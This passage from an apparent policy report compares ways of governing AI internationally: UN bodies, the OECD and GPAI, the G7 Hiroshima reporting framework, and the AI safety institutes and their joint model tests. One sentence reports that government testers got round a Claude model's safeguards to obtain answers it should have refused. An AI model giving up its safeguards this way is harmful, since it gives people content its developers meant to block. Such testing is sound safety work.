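| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training and expertise | More than 20 states had nominated centres to a UN-supported network by July 2026 |
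| Global fund for AI | Supply training, computing power, models and data below market cost | States asked for voluntary financing options; Guterres was still proposing a fund in November 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | Set common principles for the data used to train AI | States set up a UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support and coordinate the other six | The UN opened an office for all digital technology in January 2025 |

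The proposal for a fund has shrunk. Euronews (2024) reported that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to one. But the Compact did not set it up, and Guterres later submitted a report to the General Assembly on voluntary ways of paying for capacity-building. Negotiators discussed funding throughout the talks on the Compact, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025). Alison Gillwald, director of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, complained in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* that the final text had badly weakened the principle of equity and the commitments to international solidarity funding.

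States resisted the AI office in a different way. The UN turned the office of its technology envoy into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates AI policy along with other digital subjects. But when states designed the UN Panel, they did not want that office to run the panel's secretariat alone. They drew instead on a working group of many UN agencies, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Member states accepted an unpaid panel and a two-day meeting fairly quickly, but were much slower to approve money or a strong central office.

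The Advisory Body had not asked for a powerful UN body. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, discussed an international AI agency but left the idea for later, in case the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, show the UN as an "enabling connector" for the Advisory Body's proposals, with the OECD, GPAI, the G7 and the AI safety institutes around it. In that role, the UN would link other bodies' work without taking charge of it.

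### New York University's roadmap

In a more ambitious proposal, Camelli and de Mooij want the Global Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, one document with six annexes that would bring scattered initiatives together. They argue that progress on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness came only after states combined separate efforts into a single agreement on each issue.

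Two of the annexes deal with risks. One would be a framework for testing frontier models. The other would be a declaration on information integrity, covering labels for synthetic media, the duties of platforms and governments during elections, and human responsibility for what AI systems communicate. Two more annexes deal with sharing the benefits. One, supported by a voluntary trust fund, would help pay for regional computing centres, data in many languages, and AI tools that work by text message where internet connections are poor. The other would set minimum standards for governments' use of AI, including audits, human oversight, and rules for the private contractors who build most of these systems.

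Under the fifth annex, on interoperability, states would agree on the minimum that AI developers must document and disclose, and work out which parts of their laws are equivalent. Two countries could then use a template to recognise each other's documents without adopting the same law. The sixth and last annex would be an options paper on how to coordinate all the bodies working on AI.

#### A common framework for testing frontier models

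Annex I, the testing framework, is the most relevant to the AI safety institutes. Camelli and de Mooij observe that the EU has binding testing requirements for some AI systems, the United States relies largely on voluntary disclosure, and many countries cannot test AI systems at all. No global mechanism exists to compare results or advise the public on when a model is safe enough.

One proposal is for the UN Panel and national regulators to write a common framework for testing and evaluation. It would contain shared categories of risk, thresholds above which developers must disclose information, and basic transparency requirements that also apply to developers below those thresholds. The technical work would draw on what the ITU, regulators and the G7 have already done. Companies would have to take part, because they hold most of the information about their models.

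A framework of common risk categories would help governments without their own testers understand other countries' reports. If one country classes a model's hacking skills as a serious risk and another has no category for them, officials in the second country may not know what to do with the first country's test results.

But the plan gives the UN Panel work outside its mandate, which is only to synthesize existing research. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Panel as collecting and validating safety data, defining evaluation protocols and recommending benchmarks. The Panel could compare published testing methods and explain their weaknesses. To write and maintain a protocol, it would need experienced testers, access to models and probably a new resolution.

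The institutes already have such testers, but the paper's main text never mentions them. It also leaves open who would run the tests, on which models, and what would happen if a company refused access. In July 2026 the institutes' network published guidance on several technical questions that Annex I would have to answer. The annex would be more practical if it provided a way for that guidance to reach countries outside the network.

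#### Three ways to coordinate

Camelli and de Mooij name three possible models for the sixth annex: an AI governance council, an inter-agency coordination mechanism and a global observatory. They leave each model's functions and reporting lines to be set out in an options paper by the Secretary-General.

A council would presumably consist of governments. It could settle disputes over who does what, and it would have more political weight than a group of officials. But states would first have to agree on its membership, and a small council would weaken the claim to equal representation.

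An inter-agency mechanism would be the easiest to set up, since the UN already has a working group of agencies that deal with AI. It could stop UNESCO and the ITU from asking the same ministry for the same information. However, the OECD and the institutes are not UN agencies. Unless the mechanism admitted them, it would improve coordination within the UN but not change how work is divided among the UN, the OECD and the institutes.

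The third model, an observatory, would collect and publish information without telling anyone what to do. This is politically modest, but it would risk duplicating the OECD's policy observatory and incident monitor unless the UN and the OECD shared them. In 2024, the OECD offered to extend its policy database to all UN members.

Camelli and de Mooij say that the UN should not replace existing bodies, and they expect some resistance from governments that have invested in other forums. They cite the rivalry over international tax rules, where states are negotiating a UN convention alongside an older process led by the OECD and the G20. The comparison is apt because the OECD's members may be glad to share their databases with the UN and still object to the UN deciding how to use them.

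### The record of the first Global Dialogue

Attendance was the Global Dialogue's clearest success. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns in EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. On either count, more than four-fifths of UN members came. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, but that figure almost certainly excludes discussions at UNESCO, whose members adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics in 2021.

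The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit from AI or govern it, and closing them will take sustained investment.
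- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Governing AI takes cooperation among governments, companies and others, and the UN is well placed to convene them.

The four points appear to contain nothing that a delegation would have refused to accept. None of them sets out a common test, a threshold for dangerous models or a task for a particular body. Camelli and de Mooij had hoped the co-chairs would secure agreement in Geneva on the structure of their roadmap and its six annexes, but the points contain no such plan.

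Even the agreement on human rights looks weaker in the delegations' written statements than in the co-chairs' summary. Ayalew and colleagues found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The statements by Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building also did not mention human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, explicitly based their approach on human rights law. The word "convergence" in the summary reflects the co-chairs' judgement of the discussion and does not commit any delegation.

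Participants often called for some coordination of rules, but Ayalew and colleagues found that participants said very little about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security. Ayalew and colleagues saw more common ground on access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. That subject fits the UN's work on development, and they think it could lead to actual commitments.

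Groups outside government also had complaints. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a meeting in Geneva agreed that international AI governance had created places to exchange views. But they said it was unclear how those views affected outcomes, and that inclusion was often symbolic. The same criticism could be made of a summary written by two ambassadors after hearing from more than a thousand organisations.

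### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

In his opening speech in July, Guterres had already asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He argued that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, and that incompatible rules raise costs without protecting anyone.

By September, some people in the industry were calling for a pause in AI development. Guterres replied that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His point applies to voluntary promises in general, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot check that its rivals have.

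He made a more specific proposal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, when he asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework. As allAfrica reported, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for every country to put these into practice. He wanted states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and to share more information on serious incidents and near misses. The next day he repeated the main points to the UN Security Council.

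The proposal leaves room for national differences. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026), Guterres said that no single model for managing AI risks suits every country. He said all countries need comparable evaluations, shared terms, shared lessons from serious accidents, and the ability to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. The UN Panel had made a similar point the day before the summit, in a brief on capacity-building that recommended testing AI systems in local languages.

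The OECD already has a definition of AI and a common format for reporting incidents, and the network of AI safety institutes is working on comparable evaluations. A UN framework could adopt these and spread them to countries that had no part in writing them. That would be much quicker than starting from nothing, and would make a one-year deadline less unrealistic.

It is less clear how the oversight would work. Before the summit, Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," and described it as something countries could use to build their own AI safety systems, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An independent overseer under such a framework would have no legal power over a company unless a national government granted it. The overseer could publish its findings and embarrass a company that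 refused to cooperate, but Guterres seems to want more. He told the Security Council that AI makers should be held to account as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Regulators in those industries have legal powers.

More than 250 people, including representatives of AI safety bodies, attended the Bridgetown summit. It ended with a call for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. The summit did not negotiate a framework and had never planned to. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

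### Objections and replies

**Agreement among everyone may mean agreement on very little.** Supporters of the UN admit this. After the Dialogue, De Mooij wrote in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the UN's universality is both the source of its legitimacy and its greatest challenge, because it is difficult to move all countries beyond the lowest common denominator. He suggests building on subjects where agreement is already visible, such as the protection of children. Guterres has offered a pledge on child protection, under which companies would test any system that children can access, keep it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in crisis to human help.

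This is a reasonable answer for child safety and perhaps for access to AI. It works less well for frontier models, since the few countries that produce them could satisfy a vague common text without changing anything. A vague text on access would at least leave poorer countries no worse off, but a vague text on testing might falsely reassure governments that someone was checking the models.

**The UN is slow.** States promised an AI panel in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page lists consultations from January 2025, a first draft in March and a fifth reading by mid-May. The Panel published its first findings in July 2026, 22 months after the Compact was adopted. Over the same period, open models were catching up with closed ones within months.

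Defenders can fairly reply that most of those months went into building institutions that now exist. The Panel now reports every year, far more often than the UN's climate panel, and can publish briefs in between. Keeping technical details out of the negotiated text would protect better against delay, because a testing protocol negotiated line by line over two years would be out of date when it appeared. States could agree that developers must test for certain dangers and let specialists update the tests. Camelli and de Mooij do not clearly separate the duty to test from the details of the tests.

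**The UN's regular budget provides no new money for the Panel or the Dialogue.** Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that both depend on existing staff and voluntary contributions. They therefore propose only a small secretariat and would leave scientific work to the Panel and standards to the bodies that already write them. This would be enough to run a meeting and edit a document, but not to test frontier models or fund computing centres in countries that have none. Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public spending on AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. His proposed fund is meant to narrow that gap, but states have discussed such a fund since 2024 without creating one.

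**The General Assembly has scheduled only one more session of the Dialogue.** It will take place in New York in May 2027, before states review the Global Digital Compact and decide what to keep. A company or a ministry may hesitate to invest in a process that could change or end so soon. Camelli and de Mooij's 24-month roadmap would also finish after that session. If the first phase began when they published it in January 2026, the final text would be ready in about January 2028.

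The short mandate at least gives the next co-chairs a reason to produce something before the review. Unlike their predecessors, they must seek common understandings among governments. They could begin with the shared terms and incident reports that Guterres asked for, which need less money and trust than joint oversight of companies.

**The UN Panel may not be independent enough.** If the UN is to lead, governments must believe its scientists. According to Oweke, too much government involvement damages the scientific credibility of any such body, but governments may ignore its findings if it has too little contact with them. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels deal with this through a plenary of all member states, which settles the rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. The UN Panel has no such plenary.

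Oweke doubts that the Panel can stay independent of technology companies when four of its 40 members work mainly for them. He notes that some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. He also points out that the industry funds much AI research, which tilts that research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel that only reviews existing studies will inherit some of that bias even if every member is scrupulous.

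The usual reply is that the rules on disclosure and shared employers limit any one company's influence, and that experts with no industry experience might miss a lot. The Panel's conduct so far also counts in its favour. Its first brief examined an incident involving OpenAI's agents and criticised how companies currently train AI, although none of the four members works mainly for OpenAI.

The Panel's independence from the UN itself is harder to defend. Gill coordinated the UN staff who supported the preliminary report, and he promotes the risk management framework on Guterres's behalf. In that report, the Panel called a UN-based platform for developers, states and scientists a promising option but gave little evidence for preferring the UN. There is no sign that anyone pressured the Panel to write this, but a government that already distrusts the UN could easily suspect it. The Panel could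 answer that suspicion by publishing its rules on conflicts of interest and on UN staff's role in drafting.

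## The case for many linked bodies, with the OECD supplying common tools

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) called attempts to consolidate AI governance "premature" in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They recommended adding to the existing bodies and connecting them better, whereas supporters of a larger UN role see those bodies as scattered efforts that need a centre. Nobody would run a linked system, so the bodies in it would need shared definitions, data and forms to understand one another's work. The OECD already supplies many of these.

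### Why Kerry and colleagues oppose a central body

In 2023, Guterres and the leaders of OpenAI each called for an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Kerry and colleagues think AI is too varied for that model. Like electricity, it has uses in almost every field, but some of those uses threaten national security, as nuclear technology does. For example, software that predicts protein shapes can speed up the search for new drugs, but it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

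Supporters of many linked bodies consider consolidation premature because people still know so little about AI. Developers cannot fully explain how their models work, and other companies can change what a model does by training it further after its release. Governments that designed a permanent organisation now would have to guess which risks it should address. Small groups of countries can respond sooner. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the G7, the White House and the governments at the Bletchley summit had all produced commitments on advanced AI.

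Kerry and colleagues also doubt that a body that includes every country could agree on much. The United States and China both treat AI as a strategic asset, so governments that already trust each other can cooperate more deeply than the UN's whole membership can. Kerry and colleagues suggest starting each issue with the countries that matter most to it, then adding others. For military AI, those countries are the United States and China, because no wider agreement is possible without them.

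The claim that a distributed system survives failures comes from a comparison with the internet, where data takes another route if one cable breaks. In the same way, governments that reach a deadlock in one forum can continue in another. Having two bodies work on the same problem also lets governments see which approach works better. The internet has no central governing body, and a loose set of organisations agrees on its technical rules. Kerry and colleagues concede that AI raises far more questions of public policy than the internet's technical workings do, and that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

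The comparison has a weakness that they do not discuss. Spare routes help only if they do not all fail at once, and many AI bodies depend on the same few governments for money and political support. If the United States lost interest in international work on AI, the G7, the OECD and the institutes' network would all be weakened.

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, where a regime is a set of rules and institutions that governs an issue. Andrew Wyckoff, one of Kerry's co-authors, used the term in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), quoting a definition of it as a "collective of partially overlapping and non-hierarchical regimes". For instance, the OECD and UNESCO each have a recommendation on AI, and neither takes precedence over the other.

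Wyckoff sees this as a strength because small groups of like-minded countries can act quickly and avoid watering down their texts, and no single government or company can easily capture the whole system. Permanent staff at bodies such as the OECD can also keep work going when the G7 presidency rotates. He accepts that such a system needs coordination and may be somewhat incoherent. It also has no hierarchy, so nobody can settle a dispute between two bodies or assign a task that all of them have neglected.

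### From a G7 meeting to the OECD AI Principles and GPAI

Kerry and colleagues' main example begins in 2016, when Japan proposed a study of AI to the other G7 digital ministers. The OECD took on the work, which led to its AI Principles of 2019. Countries outside the G7 could join the principles, and the G20 then drew on them for its own, all without a central authority telling anyone to adopt them.

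The G7 discussions also produced GPAI, though less smoothly. According to Wyckoff, Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and France took up the idea. At the 2019 summit in Biarritz, every G7 government except the United States supported it. The United States joined in 2020, partly because it wanted to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel, so the founders changed the name. American officials also wanted GPAI to be hosted by the OECD and based on the OECD AI Principles.

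GPAI started with 15 members and soon ran into trouble. Centres in Montreal and Paris organised its working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Governments found it almost impossible to fund centres that belonged to another government, and GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary. Staff changed often. Many of the experts thought they would be advising on policy, but the United States and some large European countries wanted them only to build practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert group produced the definition of AI and the classification scheme that governments went on to use.

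In July 2024, the OECD (2024) announced that it and GPAI would combine their work on AI. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and began with 44 countries, six of them from outside the OECD, which were to take part on an equal footing. It could draw on the OECD's regular budget as well as voluntary contributions, and GPAI's experts joined the OECD's network. The Montreal and Paris centres stayed involved, along with one in Tokyo. In February 2026, GPAI (2026) welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, which brought the membership to 46 countries and the EU.

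The lesson Wyckoff drew for the UN from this history was that governments should check whether an existing body could do the job before founding a new one. He estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

GPAI's history also complicates the case for many bodies. Wyckoff expected two organisations with overlapping members and experts to do much better as one, which supports consolidation, at least on a small scale. The OECD was also involved at every stage, writing the Principles, hosting GPAI's secretariat and eventually taking GPAI in. Ideas did spread without a central authority, but they relied heavily on the OECD, and a deep cut to its AI budget would damage several parts of the network at once.

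### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

The Hiroshima reporting framework developed in a similar way. G7 leaders began a process on generative AI at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. American and European officials agreed to develop a code of conduct, based on voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading developers. By the end of the year the G7 had adopted a code of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

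The G7 then needed a way to check whether organizations were following the code. In March 2024 its ministers committed to developing a monitoring framework with the OECD's help. The OECD piloted it that summer and launched it in February 2025.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account of the first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The OECD published the first 19 reports in early May 2025, two years after the Hiroshima summit. The UN took slightly less time to get from the Global Digital Compact to its Panel's first report. The G7 wrote its code much faster than 193 countries could have, but turning that code into a working system took well over a year.

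#### What companies report and what the OECD checks

An organisation may report if it is in an OECD or GPAI member country, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and keeps its systems and information secure
- what it publishes about its AI systems
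- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it tells people that content comes from AI
- what it invests in safety research
- how it helps society benefit from AI

The OECD set no page limit, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies could write about a particular model, their policies as a whole, or both.

Each organisation must answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate and report again every year. The OECD checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting against its own report, but someone else would probably have to discover the problem first.

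#### How many have taken part

In its 2026 submission to the UN, the OECD counted "25 reports by 9 organisations" for the first round, but it probably confused organisations with countries. The OECD has published all the reports, and those from 2025 come from 25 organisations in nine countries. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), also gives 25 organisations as of May 2026.

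Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea all reported in 2025. Japanese and American organisations submitted 16 of the 25 reports. None came from China, which is outside all three groups of eligible countries.

#### What changed in May 2026

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which it had tested with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) wanted to reach beyond the developers of large models, especially to small and medium-sized companies. The questions now depend on whether an organisation develops models, builds applications on them or deploys AI systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, for instance, no longer faces questions about training data. The new version also covers AI agents, and organisations can refer to tools in the OECD's catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

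| | Published in 2025 | Published in 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Countries | 9 | 9 |
| Most reports from | Japan (9), United States (7) | France (10), Japan (8), United States (7) |
| Questions | The same 39 for everyone | Different for model developers, application developers and deployers |
| OECD check on whether answers are true | None | None |

More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half had published a report by late November. Mistral AI, the French model developer, was among those that had not. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again, but nine had not, including Amazon and SoftBank. The growth came largely from France, which had no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year it held the G7 presidency. This suggests that government encouragement increases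 reporting, and that the numbers could fall once the government's attention moves elsewhere.

That attention may already be fading. Less than three weeks after the launch, G7 leaders met in Évian and did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The OECD went on collecting reports and published 31 of them on 2 October, which supports Wyckoff's point about permanent staff.

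### Mapping the rules with Anchors and Hooks

A system with no centre is hard to navigate. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft published by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI with Microsoft, offers a method for mapping it. The method mainly covers documents such as principles, laws and standards, though users can add the bodies that wrote them.

The first step is to sort the documents into a "stack", with broad declarations at the top, laws in the middle and detailed technical standards at the bottom. The stack grew from 8 layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025. The user then arranges the documents by subject, such as transparency or safety, to make a two-dimensional map. The map shows a gap where a subject has many laws but few technical standards, and a crowded area may contain duplication.

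The method for drawing links on this map is called "Anchors and Hooks". An anchor is a document that others can build on, and a hook is a document that connects an anchor to another subject or layer. The same document can be both. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima reporting framework as an anchor for other documents on identifying and managing risk, and as a hook when someone connects it to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. A company that has already described its risk management for the OECD could use that link to see which parts of its answers might help with its European paperwork.

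Experts and officials who discussed the draft at a private meeting in April 2026 saw the OECD AI Principles and the OECD's definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal anchor. Some warned of "anchor inflation", because an anchor loses its value if every organisation insists its own document is one. They also wanted the map kept up to date, since the rules can change within a week. One idea was to link it to the OECD's policy database, its catalogue of tools and the Hiroshima reports.

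The most practical suggestion was to publish comparisons between particular sets of rules. These could save a firm work by showing, for example, that meeting its own country's framework already satisfies most of the G7's Hiroshima code and an international management standard. But a comparison cannot make two regulators accept the same document, and the OECD states that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework. The method also lets users choose which framework to compare the others against. If the EU chooses its AI Act and Japan chooses the Hiroshima code, the comparisons will show their disagreement without resolving it.

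### The UN as a conductor

Most supporters of a distributed system still want the UN involved. Kerry and colleagues give it a "vital organizing function" in spreading access to AI, because that task needs many more countries and funders than testing models does. Wyckoff wanted the UN to convene the wider community of AI bodies rather than build a new organisation.

At another private meeting, in July 2026, one speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's. In Tanner and colleagues' summary, the UN would coordinate existing institutions through relationships it already has, without producing new frameworks. In practice, it might use the Global Dialogue to ask the OECD, the institutes and the standards bodies what each is working on, point out overlaps and pass on requests from countries that belong to none of these bodies.

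The idea of the UN as a conductor is similar to the "enabling connector" in UNCTAD's slides. It conflicts more with Guterres's proposed framework, because the UN would leave safety measures and testing requirements to other bodies. It also depends on those bodies agreeing to follow the UN, which neither the OECD nor the G7 has done. The idea came from one anonymous speaker and has no budget or detailed plan. Still, it would require much less of governments than a new council or agency, and the UN could try it at the next Dialogue.

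### A system that starts with rich countries

Critics can fairly object that both of Kerry and colleagues' examples began in the G7. Kerry and colleagues concede that the G7 is "a distinctly narrow and wealthy group" but consider it a logical place to start. Many of the leading AI companies are in G7 countries, whose governments have legal power over them and can pay for experts. Good ideas can then spread to other countries. Fifty-seven countries and one region now belong to the Friends Group, which supports the Hiroshima process, and GPAI has tripled its original membership.

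The reply reasonably describes how to begin. But countries that join later mostly receive a finished text, which they can accept or refuse but have little chance to change. Even countries that accept it may not get the full benefits. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations in 13 Friends Group countries could not use the reporting framework because their countries did not meet the OECD's conditions. These countries include Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network, so its government can help write guidance on testing frontier models, but its companies cannot fill in the OECD's questionnaire.

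The OECD could fix this quickly by opening the framework to every Friends Group country, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. None of the reports published in 2026 came from any of the 13. The OECD has done better with its AI Policy Toolkit, since people from outside its membership helped identify the problems the toolkit should address. In its 2026 submission, the OECD argued that inclusion should lead to meaningful participation, which requires "the capacity and knowledge to engage". A seat at the UN or a place in the Friends Group is not enough to meet that standard.

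### Too many forums for small governments to follow

The summer of 2026 showed how demanding a distributed system can be. The G7 met in France in mid-June. In the second week of July, the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society overlapped in Geneva. China held its AI conference in Shanghai a week later, followed by meetings of Asia-Pacific governments. A large foreign ministry can send a different team to each, but a small country may have one official who covers AI along with several other subjects.

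Overlapping rules cause similar trouble. Some participants at the April meeting said that reconciling them is hardest for smaller organisations and public bodies that adopt AI, and does nothing to improve the underlying safety practices. The OECD makes a similar point about compliance costs in its 2026 submission. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, writing in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, also described a patchwork of national rules as a primary hurdle to responsible use of AI. Salesforce sells AI products across borders, so it has an interest in reducing differences between countries' rules.

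Kerry and colleagues answer that duplication is useful because it creates "natural experiments", in which some efforts succeed and others fail. Participants at the April meeting also thought that full harmonisation could pull everyone down to the weakest standard. Both points have merit, but governments will learn little from the duplication they fund unless someone measures the results. The UN Panel could not say whether the many existing governance tools work in practice.

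Common tools, such as the policy database the OECD offered to share in 2024, are the better answer. They would save a small ministry time without reducing its control, but only if the larger organisations agree to use each other's work.

### Company reports that nobody checks

The reports are also voluntary, and the OECD does not verify them. Bogen and colleagues found that most answers were general. Many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, so companies could reply that they had a privacy policy without explaining what was in it. Companies described their programmes for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones. Some of the largest model developers, which had the staff to write the fullest answers, mainly pointed to documents they had already published.

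Even so, the reporting has some value. Companies told researchers that writing a report helped them clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their own policies. A business choosing between two AI suppliers can compare their reports, and it is easier to hold a company to a public statement than to a private assurance. Version 2.0 should make comparison easier because similar organisations now answer similar questions. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could strengthen the incentive to report well by taking good reports into account when they buy AI systems. The researchers also want companies to state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked.

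Many people who make this case have ties to companies that might prefer voluntary reporting to regulation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund Brookings, which says donations do not influence its findings. One of the Bogen study's authors has since joined Amazon. The study nonetheless describes the framework's faults openly.

The reports leave out the information that matters most to a government worried about frontier models. A company can truthfully report that it tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks without saying how hard it tried or what it found. More detailed questions would help a little, but someone with the right skills has to test the model to find out whether the answer is reassuring.

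## The case for giving technical work to the safety institutes

Several governments already employ people who can test a frontier model for dangerous skills. AI safety institute staff can try to get a model to show such a skill, whereas the OECD has the developer's own description and the UN Panel has published research. Under a third view of how to divide the work, the institutes would therefore find out what advanced models can do, while the OECD would keep its principles and data and states would settle political questions at the UN.

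### What the institutes have that the OECD and the UN lack

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three concentrated on evaluations and had no power to regulate AI. They also did research, helped to develop standards, and brought governments and companies together.

Staff are the safety institutes' clearest advantage, though this argument is much stronger for the United Kingdom than for the network as a whole. In 2024 the British institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030. It had hired from large AI companies and opened an office in San Francisco to recruit more people. The American institute had only about a dozen staff and $10 million for the year, and Araujo and colleagues could not establish what Japan or France was spending.

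The larger institutes also work with developers. Before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, staff from the American and British institutes tested it during a limited period of early access and gave OpenAI their findings, according to NIST. The two institutes had also examined an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that they found people could get round its safeguards and obtain answers the model should have refused to give. A developer that hears of a weakness before release can still fix it, though neither institute could have forced OpenAI or Anthropic to do so.

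Some tests also need secrecy. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs questions that would be risky to publish, and the model's answers might be even riskier. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's policy site, points out that only government bodies with access to sensitive information may be able to run certain national security tests. The American institute, for example, worked with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks. The UN's 193 member governments seem unlikely to agree on who at the UN should see such results.

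However, an institute may have to keep test results secret even from a friendly government, because they can reveal a company's trade secrets as well as a danger to national security. The institute could therefore know something alarming about a model that the OECD and the UN Panel never learn.

When Araujo and colleagues wrote, they counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar. The network now has ten members. They had too little information to judge Singapore's institute, which has since helped lead all three of the network's joint tests. They also thought France might start a second wave of institutes more interested in innovation. France has contributed a good deal to the network, but mostly by supplying and running tests.

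The institutes' focus on safety is also less clear now that the British and American governments have given theirs new names and missions. This could make cooperation easier, because a government that dislikes talk of AI safety may still want better measurements. But it could lead the institutes to measure whatever is useful to industry and spend less time looking for dangers.

### The Future Society's hopes for the network

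The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI policy, made the case for closer cooperation just before the network's first meeting in November 2024. Its article *Safer together*, which the OECD published on its policy site, described four benefits:

- Institutes could share methods and staff, so that each learns from the others' mistakes.
- They could respond to a serious incident together if they had agreed beforehand how to share data and contact one another.
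- Each could specialise, which would reduce competition for scarce experts.
- They could recognise each other's evaluations, which would spare a developer from going through the same test in ten places.

The Future Society also saw a danger in specialisation. If one country relied on another's institute for a critical kind of test, a political dispute could leave the first country with nobody to run that test.

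Two years later, the network has made the most progress on sharing methods. Some institutes also specialise, with Singapore leading on languages and the United Kingdom on hacking. Mutual recognition of test results is much harder, because before an institute can accept a foreign result, it needs good reason to believe that it would have got roughly the same result itself.

The Future Society wanted the institutes to support the OECD and the UN, not replace them. It suggested that they help the OECD monitor the G7's Hiroshima code, assess AI risks each year and track incidents. It advised them to work with the UN more selectively, to protect their independence and technical focus, and said the UN should not let their advice crowd out countries that have no institute. It also hoped that the institutes would add technical rigour to the partnership the OECD and the UN had just announced, but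 that partnership has produced no joint assessment.

### What the joint tests taught the network

The network has published three joint tests. Their main purpose was to find out how several institutes can test a model together. The members warned against reading them as judgments of particular models.

| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October and November 2024 | Published February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
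| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in different languages; hacking | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
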